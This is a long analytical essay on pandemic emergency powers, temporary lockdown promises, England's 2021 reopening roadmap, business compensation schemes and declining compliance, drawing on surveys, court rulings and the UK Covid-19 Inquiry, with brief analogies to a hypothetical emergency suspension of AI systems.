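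In emergencies like these the governor's decisions are mostly uncontroversial and the danger soon passes. Hughes noted that a pandemic is different because it goes from an acute stage to a chronic one and "can hover for weeks and even months". That was an underestimate, since Wolf was still renewing the 2020 declaration more than a year later. Pennsylvania's legislators had considered how long an emergency might last when they passed their law in 1978, and their one significant change to the section on declarations was to raise the limit from thirty days to ninety.

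A long emergency changes the kind of decision a governor has to make. In the first week governors had to decide whether to act at all, and nearly all of them did. By the autumn they were deciding how many tables a restaurant could fill and whether schools should open before bars. Legislatures normally settle such conflicts between groups of citizens. But the emergency statutes gave legislatures few ways to take part, because the drafters had in mind disasters that would end before a legislature could meet.

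### Speed and democratic consent

*Binding the Bound* (Weiss, 2021) bases an argument about democratic legitimacy on this mismatch. A survey of all fifty states' emergency laws found that 37 let the governor suspend statutes or regulations that hindered the response. Most states also limited the governor's emergency powers. In 28 states, a declaration or suspension expired after a fixed time, though the governor could usually renew it alone, and in 27 the legislature could end the emergency by resolution. States that gave the governor more power generally imposed more of these limits.

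Weiss criticizes the legislature's check on emergency orders for being all or nothing in most states. Only Kansas and New York let legislators cancel an individual order. Elsewhere, a majority that objected to, say, the closure of garden centres had to end the whole emergency or leave the order alone. Few legislators wanted to end the emergency in the middle of a pandemic, and governors knew this, so the threat gave legislators little bargaining power. Boucek and colleagues make the same criticism.

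Weiss thinks this reduced compliance. People are more willing to obey a rule they dislike if they believe its makers heard their concerns, and lockdowns depended heavily on willing obedience. The arrangement also gave opposition politicians an incentive to be reckless. Because the governor alone would be blamed for deaths or bankruptcies, they could denounce the rules and propose extreme alternatives without answering for the results.

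The survey shows clearly how little say legislatures had, but the evidence for a link to compliance is weaker. It comes largely from general research into why people obey the law, and party loyalty is an obvious rival explanation. In an April 2020 poll that Weiss cites, 82 per cent of Democrats but only 42 per cent of Republicans thought state lockdowns constitutional. A vote in the legislature might have narrowed that gap, or legislators might have divided along the same party lines. England's experience suggests that a formal vote adds little if it comes late. MPs could approve or reject regulations but not amend them, and they sometimes voted on rules that ministers had already replaced.

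The main reply is that legislatures could not have acted in time. Kentucky's legislature may sit for only sixty days in even-numbered years and thirty in odd ones, and only the governor can call it back into session. Without emergency powers, Hughes reasoned, the state could not have responded quickly for much of the year. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab argues more broadly that legislatures are badly suited to managing a crisis, and criticises the many states that have since cut their governors' powers. As Pennsylvania's former general counsel, Schwab has experience of the work but is not a neutral judge of it.

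This reply is convincing for March 2020, when cases were doubling every few days, but much less so for the following winter. Some legislatures could also have acted early. Hughes pointed out that Michigan's meets throughout the year and that Wisconsin's can call itself into session. Kentucky's legislature happened to be in session when the pandemic arrived, and by 30 March it had passed a law that recognised the governor's emergency and set out how it could end. The British Parliament passed a far longer law in days, but only by barely examining it.

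Weiss agrees that the governor should move first, but proposes a fast-track procedure in which the governor's measures take effect at once and legislators then vote on their substance. Schwab, who defends strong governors, also favours calling legislatures into session automatically and letting them modify particular orders without ending the whole emergency.

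## The promise that it was temporary

Legislators who wrote emergency laws for floods assumed that the danger would soon pass, and in March 2020 officials told business owners that the closures would be short too. Officials can make a measure "temporary" in three ways. They can announce a length, such as the White House's "15 days to slow the spread". They can add a sunset clause, which ends a law or order on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Or they can set an end condition, a checkable fact that ends the restriction once it occurs, such as the number of hospital patients falling below a set level. In the first weeks, owners heard mostly about announced lengths.

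### Which promises bound anyone

The announced durations were not binding. The 15 days President Trump announced on 16 March 2020 applied to federal guidelines, while the governors who closed businesses set their own dates. In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson said on 23 March, in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), that the government would "look again in three weeks" and relax the rules if the evidence allowed. He promised only a review of the closures, but three weeks was the one length of time in the speech that a shopkeeper could plan around.

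England's lockdown order, *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020*, required the health secretary to review the restrictions by 16 April and then at least every 21 days, which the government later lengthened to 28. The regulations were set to expire after six months. He also had to lift any restriction as soon as he considered it no longer necessary. That rule resembled an end condition, but it depended on his opinion rather than on a fact that a business owner could check.

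Sunset clauses constrained governments more than speeches did, because a minister who let one run out lost the power to enforce the rules. But governments could usually renew them easily. *The Lockdown Showdown*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that Pennsylvania's governor renewed a 90-day emergency declaration four times in the first eleven months, and that Idaho's governor renewed his ten times before legislators ended it. In England, ministers could amend the expiry date. An amendment in September 2021 gave *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) (No. 3) Regulations 2020*, which dated from July 2020, an expiry date of 24 March 2022.

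England also tried a much shorter sunset clause. *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Local COVID-19 Alert Level) (Very High) (England) Regulations* (2020), which imposed the strictest local rules that October, set each area's listing to expire after 28 days. The clause was never really tested, because a national lockdown replaced the local rules on 5 November, before the first listing ran out.

Expiry dates mainly gave ministers a deadline for justifying the rules again, which is still useful. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended time limits and regular reporting for future emergency powers, and many American states have shortened the time limits on their own emergency powers since the lockdowns.

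### Why a short closure meets less resistance

A firm can survive a short closure by drawing on savings or paying its rent late, although many small firms had only a few weeks' cash. Challenging the order in court may also take longer than waiting for it to end. Even the fast-tracked Pennsylvania case took almost three weeks, and the Court of Appeal ruled on Simon Dolan's challenge in England five months after the pubs had reopened. A trade association that opposed a popular measure would have risked its reputation to protect a few weeks of sales.

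A short closure is also easier for officials to order, because they don't have to decide how much economic damage they would accept to prevent a given number of deaths. The Imperial College estimate that restrictions might be needed for 18 months or more had already raised that question. A government that asked employers to accept 18 months would have had to say who would pay, which industries would reopen first and when the cost would become too high. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments entered the first lockdown with a strategy for when or how to leave it. They could begin without one because they had promised a review in three weeks.

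### What Italians said about extensions

This account of firms and officials is based on their incentives, but researchers have measured how households respond to the promised length of a lockdown. The best evidence comes from Italy, where the government initially said the national lockdown would last until 3 April 2020. On 1 April it extended the lockdown to 13 April, and on 10 April it extended it again to 3 May.

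Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with COVID-19 Social-Distancing Measures in Italy*, surveyed 894 residents between 18 and 20 March, before the first extension. They reminded respondents that the official end date was 3 April and asked what they thought would really happen. Only 2.8 per cent believed the measures would end on that date. About 43 per cent expected an extension of a few weeks, 20 per cent a few months, and 34 per cent an indefinite extension.

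Each respondent then considered three possible extensions in random order, lasting a few weeks, a few months, or indefinitely ("until deemed necessary"). For each, they said whether they would isolate more, carry on as before, isolate less or perhaps stop following the rules. The researchers compared each extension with what that person had expected, so an indefinite extension was a large unpleasant surprise for someone who had expected a few more weeks.

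People who faced an extension much longer than they expected were less willing to increase their isolation. Among them, the ratio of those who would isolate more to those who would carry on as before was about 40 per cent lower than among people whose expectations matched the extension. Respondents who already followed all six recommended distancing practices reacted most strongly. In that group, the ratio of those who would isolate less to those who would carry on as before was about three times as high when the extension was much longer than expected.

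Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey twice in April and pooled the results from about 2,700 respondents. In *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures*, they report that an extension much longer than expected roughly doubled the ratio of people who would comply less to people who would carry on as before. Extensions shorter than expected made no clear difference. The gap between the most compliant respondents and the rest largely disappeared in the pooled sample. In every scenario, between 63 and 70 per cent of respondents said they would carry on as before.

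The reaction was strongest among people who had believed the official date. For them, an extension of any length multiplied the ratio by about 2.7. Few people believed the date in March, but nearly 40 per cent did by late April. A missed date seems to do the most damage late in a lockdown, when people have begun to count on it. Phone location data fit this pattern, since close contact stayed near zero after the first extension and rose after the second. But Briscese and colleagues note that better weather and falling case numbers may also explain the rise.

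The survey measured intentions, not behaviour. The researchers also could not assign expectations at random, so people who expected an early end may have differed from the others in other ways. The results held after the researchers adjusted for living in a badly hit region and for fear of the virus, though only the first round measured that fear. The survey did not test firms, but an owner who has ordered stock and recalled staff for a reopening date probably has even more reason than a household to resent a delay.

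### England's extensions and changing aims

England's closures lasted, with interruptions, for sixteen months.

| Date | What the government announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020 | Lockdown, with a review in three weeks | Extension on 16 April |
| 16 April 2020 | At least three more weeks | Non-essential shops reopened on 15 June, pubs and restaurants on 4 July |
| 31 October 2020 | Second lockdown, from 5 November to 2 December | Ended on time, but regional restrictions replaced it |
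| 4 January 2021 | Third lockdown, with hopes of easing from mid-February | Schools reopened on 8 March, non-essential shops on 12 April |
| 22 February 2021 | Last restrictions to end no earlier than 21 June | Postponement on 14 June |
| 14 June 2021 | Last restrictions to end on 19 July | Most ended on 19 July |

Clothes shops closed in March 2020 with a promise of a review in three weeks, but they stayed shut for twelve weeks. Nightclubs closed on 21 March 2020 and could not reopen until 19 July 2021.

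The second lockdown ended on its announced date, but this gave many businesses little relief. *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (All Tiers) (England) Regulations 2020* took effect on 2 December and placed nearly all of England in the two stricter of three tiers. Pubs and restaurants in the strictest tier could sell only takeaways. England was back in lockdown about five weeks later.

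The government's stated aim changed too. On 16 March, Johnson said in *PM statement on coronavirus* (2020) that the objective was to "delay and flatten the peak" of the epidemic. The next day he said that the disease must not overwhelm the NHS, the public health service, and on 20 March he repeated an ambition to turn the tide within three months. Under these aims, the closures had to last only until hospitals could cope.

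Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab set a more demanding standard on 16 April. In *Foreign Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), Raab argued that relaxing the rules early would mean longer restrictions and more economic damage. Katy Balls, writing in the *Spectator*, listed his five conditions for any easing: an NHS that could cope, a sustained fall in daily deaths, falling infections, enough tests and protective equipment, and no risk of a second peak. The aim was now to suppress the virus. Balls thought the first three conditions might be feasible within three weeks but found the other two vague. Without a vaccine, any reopening risked a second peak, and by May ministers had narrowed that condition to a peak that would overwhelm the NHS.

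By February 2021 the government was waiting for vaccines. The Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), which set out the plan for reopening England, put them "at the heart" of its strategy, and over 17 million people in the UK had already received a dose. This aim overlapped with the earlier one of protecting hospitals, since Johnson had mentioned work on a vaccine in his address of 23 March 2020 and protecting hospitals remained a condition for reopening to the end. But vaccination meant the closures could end without the virus disappearing. An emergency AI suspension would need a comparable condition for ending, such as a fix for the fault that had caused the danger.

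### The roadmap of February 2021

The reopening plan, known as the roadmap, combined dates with conditions. England would reopen in four steps, and before each one ministers would apply four tests:

- The vaccine programme was continuing successfully.
- Vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths sufficiently among those who had received them.
- Infection rates did not risk a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on the NHS.
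- New variants had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks.

The steps were at least five weeks apart, because the effects of one step took about four weeks to show in the data and the Cabinet Office promised businesses and the public a further week's notice of the next. Schools could reopen from 8 March, shops and outdoor hospitality no earlier than 12 April, indoor hospitality no earlier than 17 May, and the remaining closed businesses no earlier than 21 June. *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (Steps) (England) Regulations 2021* gave the plan legal force, with a review at least every 35 days and an expiry date of 30 June, but the four tests had no legal force of their own.

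The first three steps went ahead on their earliest dates. But by June the more infectious Delta variant accounted for 96 per cent of recently analysed cases. The COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), a paper for a cabinet committee, concluded that England had met the two tests on vaccines, might not meet the one on hospital pressure, and had failed the one on variants. Infections were doubling about every 13 days, and perhaps every 7. Modelling suggested that a four-week delay would lower the peak of infections leading to hospital admission by 30 to 50 per cent, while a shorter delay would do much less and a longer one would add little. Ministers moved the last step to 19 July and extended the regulations to the end of 18 July, subject to a vote in Parliament.

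The tests therefore affected a real decision, and the government kept to it under pressure. RTÉ News (2021) reported that Conservative MPs were furious, and Alliance News' *UK PM sets new July 19 date to end Covid curbs* reported that the delay had been described as a "devastating blow" to the night-time industry. Many people had evidently treated 21 June as a promise, although the roadmap described its dates as "wholly contingent on the data". Johnson encouraged them to treat 19 July the same way by calling it a "terminus date".

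The tests looked more flexible in July. The government announced in *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4* that England had met all four, although new cases exceeded 30,000 a day and were rising. Under the conditions of April 2020, rising infections would have ruled out any easing. Vaccination was a good reason for a different standard. According to *Moving to step 4 of the roadmap* (2021), the pause had allowed about 7 million more doses, and two-thirds of adults were due to have been offered a second dose by 19 July. But Delta, which had caused England to fail the test on variants in June, was still spreading.

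Johnson (2021), in *PM statement at coronavirus press conference*, also argued that school holidays would slow the virus, whereas waiting until September would mean reopening in colder weather with pupils back in class. These were sensible arguments about timing, but they were not among the four tests. The tests also had no numerical thresholds, which made them looser than true end conditions and gave ministers wide discretion to decide when England had passed them.

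Even so, the conditions set in 2021 proved more reliable than the dates given in 2020. The last step of the seventeen-week roadmap came four weeks late, while the first closure of non-essential shops had lasted four times as long as the promised wait for a review. Vaccines explain much of the difference, because ministers had nothing comparable to wait for in 2020, and the conditions Raab set that April did not prevent two more lockdowns. But when the roadmap was delayed, ministers could at least tell businesses which test England had failed and what another four weeks would achieve.

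### Deception or honest revision

Critics regard the early promises as a deception, and they have some evidence. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, wrote in a memoir that she began looking for ways to extend the 15 days almost as soon as Trump agreed to them. British ministers had seen the 18-month estimate before they promised a review in three weeks. In April 2020 they refused to discuss an exit strategy in public because, Balls reported, they thought it would distract from the message about social distancing.

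Governments may instead have revised their plans honestly as they learned more. Johnson had made any relaxation conditional on the evidence, and deaths had risen sharply by the first review. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reported 861 more hospital deaths on 16 April, bringing the total to 13,729, compared with 335 reported deaths when the lockdown began. The lack of an exit strategy also suggests that British ministers were not hiding a timetable. In the United States, Trump said in late March that he hoped to reopen the country by Easter, so he, at least, seems to have expected a short closure.

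Honest revision explains most of the British extensions better than deception does. The estimate of 18 months was public, and the Italian survey suggests that few people there took the first official date literally. But some officials expected a long closure and left a short figure uncorrected because people would accept it more easily. That was misleading even where no one lied, and business owners had to plan around dates that the government's own advisers had reason to doubt.

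Unreliable dates cost businesses money, whatever the officials' motives are. Jordan Serulneck, who co-owns a brewery in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, told Reason that the business spent more than $10,000 on a heated patio for the winter of 2020. In late November the governor gave two days' notice of new restrictions for the night before Thanksgiving, and in December he banned indoor dining until after the new year. If the state had published the infection levels at which it would restrict restaurants again, the owners could have judged the risk before spending the money.

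## Wage subsidies and business support: what compensation bought

Owners who did not know how long a closure would last could not be sure their cash would outlast it. Government payments made their businesses more likely to survive, and gave ministers an answer to the complaint that a few industries were losing money to protect everyone. The sums are well documented, but it is much harder to show how much the payments reduced opposition.

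### Whom the payments protected

Governments paid through several channels at once, and each channel protected different people.

| Payment | Terms in 2020 | Whom it mainly protected |
|---|---|---|
| UK furlough | 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month | Employees, and employers who wanted them back |
| German short-time work (*Kurzarbeit*) | 60% of the net pay lost to shorter hours, or 67% for parents, with higher rates after several months | Employees, and employers who wanted to keep them |
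| US unemployment supplement | $600 a week on top of state benefit, until the end of July | Workers, whether or not their employer survived |
| US Paycheck Protection loans | About two and a half months' payroll, which firms could keep if they spent it on wages and certain other costs | Business owners, their creditors and some of their workers |
| English business grants | Usually £10,000 or £25,000 in the first round | Small firms and their landlords |
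| UK Bounce Back loans | Up to £50,000, with a full state guarantee | Lenders, and firms that could repay later |

The British government announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020, the day it told pubs and restaurants to close. Employers claimed the money from HMRC, the tax authority, and passed it on to their staff. HMRC already held payroll records, so it could open the scheme within a month. Employers claimed for more than a million jobs in the first eight and a half hours. The scheme had supported 11.7 million jobs in total when it closed on 30 September 2021.

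Richard Wright, who opened the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) hearings on the economic response on 24 November, said furlough cost £69 billion gross and £54 billion net, and saved about 4 million jobs. On those figures, around two-thirds of the jobs it supported would have survived without it. Wright put the "deadweight", money firms claimed within the rules but did not need, at only £3.3 billion, so the two estimates must use different definitions of need.

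German employers could cut a worker's hours and have the state replace part of the lost pay, so a factory with half its orders could keep all its staff on half time. About 6 million people were on this scheme, known as short-time work, in April 2020. Britain's furlough scheme initially barred furloughed staff from doing any work for their employer, and didn't allow them to work part-time until July.

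The United States put more of its money into supporting people who lost their jobs. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that, with the extra $600 a week, about three-quarters of unemployed workers who qualified for regular benefits could receive more than their old wages. These payments protected workers' incomes but not their jobs. The Paycheck Protection Program was meant to protect jobs by lending mainly to firms with up to 500 employees and forgiving the loans if the firms spent enough of the money on payroll. Airlines had a separate wage fund.

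Besides wages, a closed firm must still pay rent, insurance and loan repayments, and a grant that covers these costs may go almost straight to the landlord. A loan guarantee protects the bank, because the state repays the bank if the firm cannot. Britain's first pandemic loan scheme for small firms guaranteed only part of each loan, and banks carried out their normal checks, which often took many weeks. The Bounce Back scheme, which opened on 4 May 2020, guaranteed the whole amount and required no credit checks. It lent more than £45 billion to over 1.5 million applicants.

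The schemes did not cover everyone. Britain's programme for the self-employed paid 2.9 million people, but it excluded anyone who had earned more than £50,000 and, at first, anyone who had recently become self-employed. Confusion over the payroll cut-off date for furlough left it unclear whether an estimated 470,000 employees were covered.

### How long a closed firm could last

To see what each kind of payment did for an owner, suppose a firm with no sales has £20,000 in cash, fixed costs of £10,000 a month and a monthly wage bill of £30,000. The number of months it can last is its cash divided by the monthly costs it still has to pay.

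| Support | Cash available | Monthly costs | Time until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20,000 | £40,000 | 0.5 months |
| State pays 80% of wages | £20,000 | £16,000 | 1.25 months |
| The same, plus a £10,000 grant | £30,000 | £16,000 | Almost 1.9 months |
| The same, plus a £50,000 loan | £80,000 | £16,000 | 5 months |

England's clothes shops stayed shut for twelve weeks in 2020. Even with wage support and a grant, this firm would have run out of money before it could reopen. The loan would have let it last until then, but it would have reopened owing two and a half times its original savings.

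The example assumes that the owner pays the last fifth of wages, which British employers did not have to do in the spring. If the staff accept 80 per cent of their pay, the firm's monthly costs fall to £10,000. With the grant, it then lasts three months, just long enough to reopen. The workers have in effect contributed £6,000 a month to keep it solvent.

The timing of the payments also mattered. Furlough claims did not open until 20 April, so a firm that paid its staff at the end of March had to find the money itself. The firm in this example could not have met its full March payroll. English councils paid the first grants quickly, distributing 70 per cent of the money within four weeks of receiving it on 1 April, but some owners had already dismissed staff. One told the inquiry's listening exercise that they had to make 80 per cent of their workforce redundant.

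*The impact of COVID-19 on small business outcomes and expectations* (Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of more than 5,800 American small businesses, conducted between 28 March and 4 April. The median firm with monthly expenses above $10,000 had enough cash for about two weeks, and 43 per cent of the businesses had already closed temporarily. Asked to imagine a crisis lasting one month, 72 per cent of owners expected to be open at the end of the year, compared with 47 per cent for a crisis lasting four months.

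The respondents belonged to an online business network and chose to take part, so they may not represent small firms in general. They were also reporting expectations, not outcomes. But the survey gives a good idea of what owners feared. For many of them, a closure of unknown length without support threatened the firm's survival, so they had strong reason to oppose it.

### Compliance and consent

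At the closing hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) on 18 December, the Treasury's barrister argued that financial support had "enabled people to comply" with the restrictions. The argument is plausible because many people could not otherwise have afforded to stay at home. Wright had told the inquiry that fewer than one in ten low earners could work from home, compared with half of those in the best-paid jobs, and that 55 per cent of adults in low- to middle-income families had no savings.

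There is also some direct evidence that compensation affects compliance. Bodas and Peleg (2020) asked Israeli adults in February whether they would obey an order to isolate after exposure to the virus. If the state replaced their lost wages, 94 per cent said they would, compared with less than 57 per cent without compensation. In the United States, Wright, Sonin and colleagues (2020) used phone location data to show that people in poorer counties reduced their movements less under stay-at-home orders than people in richer ones.

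However, the Israeli survey measured intentions about a personal quarantine, and poorer counties differ from richer ones in more than savings. For instance, they have more workers in jobs that stayed open. The Treasury was also defending its own record, and its barrister did not compare people who qualified for British support with people who narrowly missed out, which would have been a stronger test. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, told the inquiry that many low-paid workers still could not afford to isolate, partly because statutory sick pay was so low.

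All of this evidence concerns households. A waiter whose restaurant has shut has no shift to go to, whatever the state pays, but the owner might defy the order, sue or lobby against it. An owner can also obey an order while opposing it. The Treasury's barrister said the main British business groups acknowledged that support had saved firms and jobs, but they could believe that and still think the closures were too long or too broad.

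Firms obeyed the first orders before they knew what they would receive. Italy closed its restaurants and most shops on 12 March 2020, five days before the government issued its main relief decree. Many American governors had shut businesses before Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March. Firms therefore did not need compensation to comply in the first weeks, when fear of the virus was high and owners expected to reopen soon. Compensation probably mattered more once a typical small firm had used up its two weeks of cash.

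Wage support did not satisfy firms whose potential losses went beyond their wage bills. Italy's long-established *Cassa integrazione* fund paid idle workers about 80 per cent of their wages, up to a fairly low cap, and the government expanded it in March. Confindustria still fought the factory closures because payments to workers could not replace the foreign contracts that exporters feared losing.

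Compensation had a clearer effect on governments. Wales and Scotland could impose their own restrictions, but the UK Treasury controlled the furlough scheme. In October 2020 employers had to pay 20 per cent of furloughed workers' wages, and both governments asked the UK government for more generous support as they tightened their rules. It refused until England was about to lock down as well. Scotland used its own funds to cover the employers' share for firms it closed in five health board areas.

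The Welsh government told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the same problem stopped it from acting on scientific advice when the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021. It said its ministers wanted tighter restrictions but could not soften the economic damage because the Treasury would not revive the support schemes. This is one side's account of a funding dispute, and Wales did close its nightclubs that December. But the account suggests that ministers treated compensation as a condition for closing businesses, even where the law allowed them to do so without it.

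### Greater Manchester, October 2020

The same issue led to a public confrontation in England. In October 2020 the government wanted to place Greater Manchester under its strictest local rules, which would close betting shops, pubs that did not serve meals, and some other businesses. Furlough was due to end on 31 October, and its replacement would pay staff of closed businesses two-thirds of their wages, up to £2,100 a month.

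Andy Burnham, the region's mayor, and local council leaders demanded the 80 per cent that workers had received in the spring. At that rate, a bar worker on £1,500 a month would have received £1,200 instead of £1,000. Ministers replied that Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, would top up the lowest incomes. The TUC later pointed out to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that savings, a partner's income or the cap on total benefits could stop a low-paid worker from receiving that help.

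Under the two-thirds scheme, employers would owe only pension and national insurance contributions for staff sent home, whereas in October they had to pay a fifth of their wages. The loss fell on the workers, and the politicians who represented them led the resistance.

Local leaders first asked for £90 million, then lowered their request to £65 million. The government offered £60 million. Talks broke down on 20 October over the £5 million difference, and the prime minister imposed the restrictions anyway, from 23 October. Lancashire's leaders had accepted a package a few days earlier.

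The £5 million gap was tiny compared with the furlough scheme, which cost tens of billions. The government was probably more worried about the precedent, since every region that entered the top tier could have asked for the same terms. Burnham also doubted that the new rules would work, so more money might not have ended the dispute. But the two sides spent most of their time negotiating over the amount, which suggests that the region's leaders would have accepted the closures for not much more than the government offered.

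The government extended furlough at 80 per cent on 31 October, the day the prime minister announced England's second lockdown. Greater Manchester, Scotland and Wales could conclude that the Treasury would pay for this only once the restrictions reached the rest of England. The apparent unfairness may have harmed cooperation with the government as much as the lower rate did.

### No right to compensation in American courts

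Some American owners argued that the constitution entitled them to payment. The Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". This plainly applies when a state seizes land for a road, but it is harder to tell whether it applies when a state leaves the owner in possession and forbids the use that makes the property worth having.

A Michigan gym made this argument most clearly when it sued the state. Michigan closed its gyms in March 2020, and this one could not reopen until 9 September. The gym accepted that the closure served a public purpose and did not dispute that the governor had acted prudently. It asked only that the public, which benefited, should pay. A lower court let the claim proceed, partly because the state had produced no evidence for keeping gyms shut after casinos reopened in August.

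The state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Markey (2022), in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v State of Michigan*, worked through the three ways in which the gym might have had a valid claim:

- **Physical taking.** The state must pay if it occupies or seizes property, but it had never taken possession of the gym.
- **Total loss of use.** The state must also pay if a rule removes all of a property's economic value. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe in this way, since land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. The gym had been shut for six months, and its own complaint said that the orders had "very nearly" destroyed the property's value.
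- **The balancing test.** In other cases courts weigh the economic impact of a rule, its interference with the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. The first two favoured the gym, but Markey gave them little weight because the closure was short. The third strongly favoured the state, which was trying to stop a deadly disease.

Markey listed 17 earlier rulings on such claims and knew of no federal court or state appeals court that had accepted one. The Michigan Supreme Court let the decision stand by five votes to two (CBS News, *Michigan Supreme Court says businesses can't get state compensation over COVID closures*). The two dissenters argued that courts must make the government pay for what it takes "even in times of crisis" (WDET, *Michigan Supreme Court sides with state in COVID-19 shutdown cases*). The U.S. Supreme Court declined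 to hear the gym's appeal on 2 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*).

Six months is short relative to the life of a building, which is what takings law mainly protects, but very long for a business with two weeks of cash. Markey noted that owners generally cannot recover lost profits even when the state formally condemns their property, so takings law was poorly suited to the gym's real loss from the start.

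Schwab supports the general rule with *Gonzales v. Inslee*, a 2023 decision from Washington State, but that case involved landlords rather than closed businesses. The court held that a ban on evicting tenants for unpaid rent was not a physical taking, since the landlords had let the tenants in voluntarily. The landlords had not asked the court to apply the balancing test. The law on evictions is also less settled than the law on closures. WMFHA, a group whose members include apartment owners, argued that the ruling conflicted with a federal appeals court's 2022 decision on a similar ban in Minnesota.

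González nonetheless acknowledged that landlords had borne the cost of a public need, and noted that legislators had funded part of it, including 658 million dollars in Washington State for rent and utility bills. Closed businesses were in the same position, and American courts generally let elected politicians decide whether to pay them, how much and on what terms. Courts might also let politicians decide who should be paid if a government halted AI systems.

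### What the American loans cost

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent businesses about 800 billion dollars. The government eventually forgave almost all of it. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) found that 94 per cent of small businesses received at least one loan.

"The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program: Where Did the Money Go and Why Did It Go There?" uses payroll records to estimate how many jobs the loans saved. Among other comparisons, it looks at firms just above and below the programme's size limit. A firm with 490 workers could usually borrow and one with 510 usually could not, but the two should otherwise have fared about the same. The paper estimates that the loans preserved 2 to 3 million job-years of employment (a job-year is one job kept for one year). Each job-year cost between 169,000 and 258,000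 dollars, several times what a typical worker at a small firm earns in a year.

The cost was so high because most of the firms would have kept most of their workers anyway. In 2020 a borrower had to certify that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary, but did not have to show that sales had fallen. An accountancy firm whose staff worked from home could borrow on the same terms as a restaurant the governor had closed. Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to owners and shareholders, and through them to creditors and suppliers. About three-quarters of the benefit reached the richest fifth of households.

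British furlough looks much cheaper, at £13,500 per job (a net cost of £54 billion divided by 4 million jobs). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one counts jobs rather than job-years and relies on an estimate the Treasury uses in its own defence. But furlough paid only for workers whose employers had sent them home, so firms that were still busy had less reason to claim.

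The loans had purposes besides saving jobs. Money that reached a landlord or supplier could keep that business solvent too. Paying almost every small firm also left fewer owners aggrieved at missing out, which may have made the closures easier to sustain politically. A cost per job would not include that benefit, which is also hard to confirm because so few firms were left out that there is almost no one to compare the recipients with.

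The main defence is that governments had no time to be selective. The British business department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that in the spring of 2020 ministers could avoid either mass business failures or unacceptable fraud, but not both. The American survey supports this, since a two-week delay for checks would have exhausted the median firm's cash reserve. Skipping checks was also expensive. Lenders suspect fraud in about £1.9 billion of Bounce Back loans, and English councils paid out around £1 billion in the first round of grants in error or to people not entitled to it.

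Autor and colleagues accept that the United States could not have targeted its loans well in April 2020, because it lacked the administrative systems to identify firms in distress. They see that as a reason to build them before the next emergency. The TUC similarly argues for a permanent short-time work scheme in Britain, like those 23 OECD countries already have. Germany introduced its first version in 1910 and only had to loosen the rules in March 2020, while British officials had to design furlough from nothing in 55 hours.

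Rishi Sunak, then finance minister, told the inquiry that complexity slows a scheme down and that a simple scheme does more to reassure the public. The German example weakens this objection, since a complex scheme can pay quickly if employers already know how to use it. But such a scheme still reaches only the people it was designed for. German short-time work covered employees, so the self-employed had to wait for separate grants.

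## Why support and compliance fell

Government payments helped firms and workers get through the closures but did not keep the closures popular. In March 2020, more than nine in ten British respondents backed the lockdown, and opposition parties in much of Europe supported their governments. By the following winter, that consensus had broken down in many countries.

Public support, compliance, enforcement and political agreement eroded at different speeds. Support is how many people approve of the rules, and compliance is how many follow them. Enforcement is how readily officials punish those who don't, and political agreement is how far the main parties back the same measures. A café owner who thinks a closure is pointless may obey it for fear of a fine, while a customer who approves of it may still visit friends. A firm that wants to reopen gains more from weak enforcement than from falling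 support, because it can open without persuading anyone.

### Support and compliance

Public support fell in most places where researchers measured it, but seldom collapsed. De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, cite American surveys in which support for social distancing fell from 89 per cent in April 2020 to 79 per cent in July and 78 per cent in November. They also followed 54,010 people in the Netherlands from April 2020 to May 2021, and found that average support for every type of measure stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

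*The limitations of polling data in understanding public support* compared the views of a small British panel in June and December 2020. By December, support had fallen for every policy but was still positive for most. Closing pubs, restaurants and non-essential shops still scored above 3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Limits on funerals and on visits to dying patients had started lower and fell close to zero. Business closures were therefore among the restrictions that best kept public support.

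Compliance depended on how demanding a rule was. In 14 countries surveyed between March and December 2020, mask wearing rose while physical distancing declined, though the decline slowed and partly reversed. *Flagging vs rising adherence* describes phone data from 124 countries in which time spent at home closely followed the strictness of the rules at first. It then fell a little faster than governments relaxed the rules, after which the gap stayed roughly constant. People in Austria complied less in the second lockdown than in the first, except with mask rules, according to *Perceptions of Covid-19 lockdowns and related public health measures in Austria*.

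Italy's regional tiers allow a more direct comparison between strict and mild rules. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* (2024) measured compliance with limits on movement from November 2020 to May 2021. Compliance fell twice as fast in the strictest tier, where most shops had to close, as in the mildest.

### Tesla at Fremont

Enforcement is harder to measure than opinion because officials rarely record a decision not to act. The best-known case is Tesla's car factory in Fremont, California, which employed about 10,000 people. Alameda County issued a stay-at-home order in mid-March 2020 and classed the factory as non-essential, but Tesla kept it running for about another week. Tesla closed it on 23 March after a public dispute involving the county sheriff.

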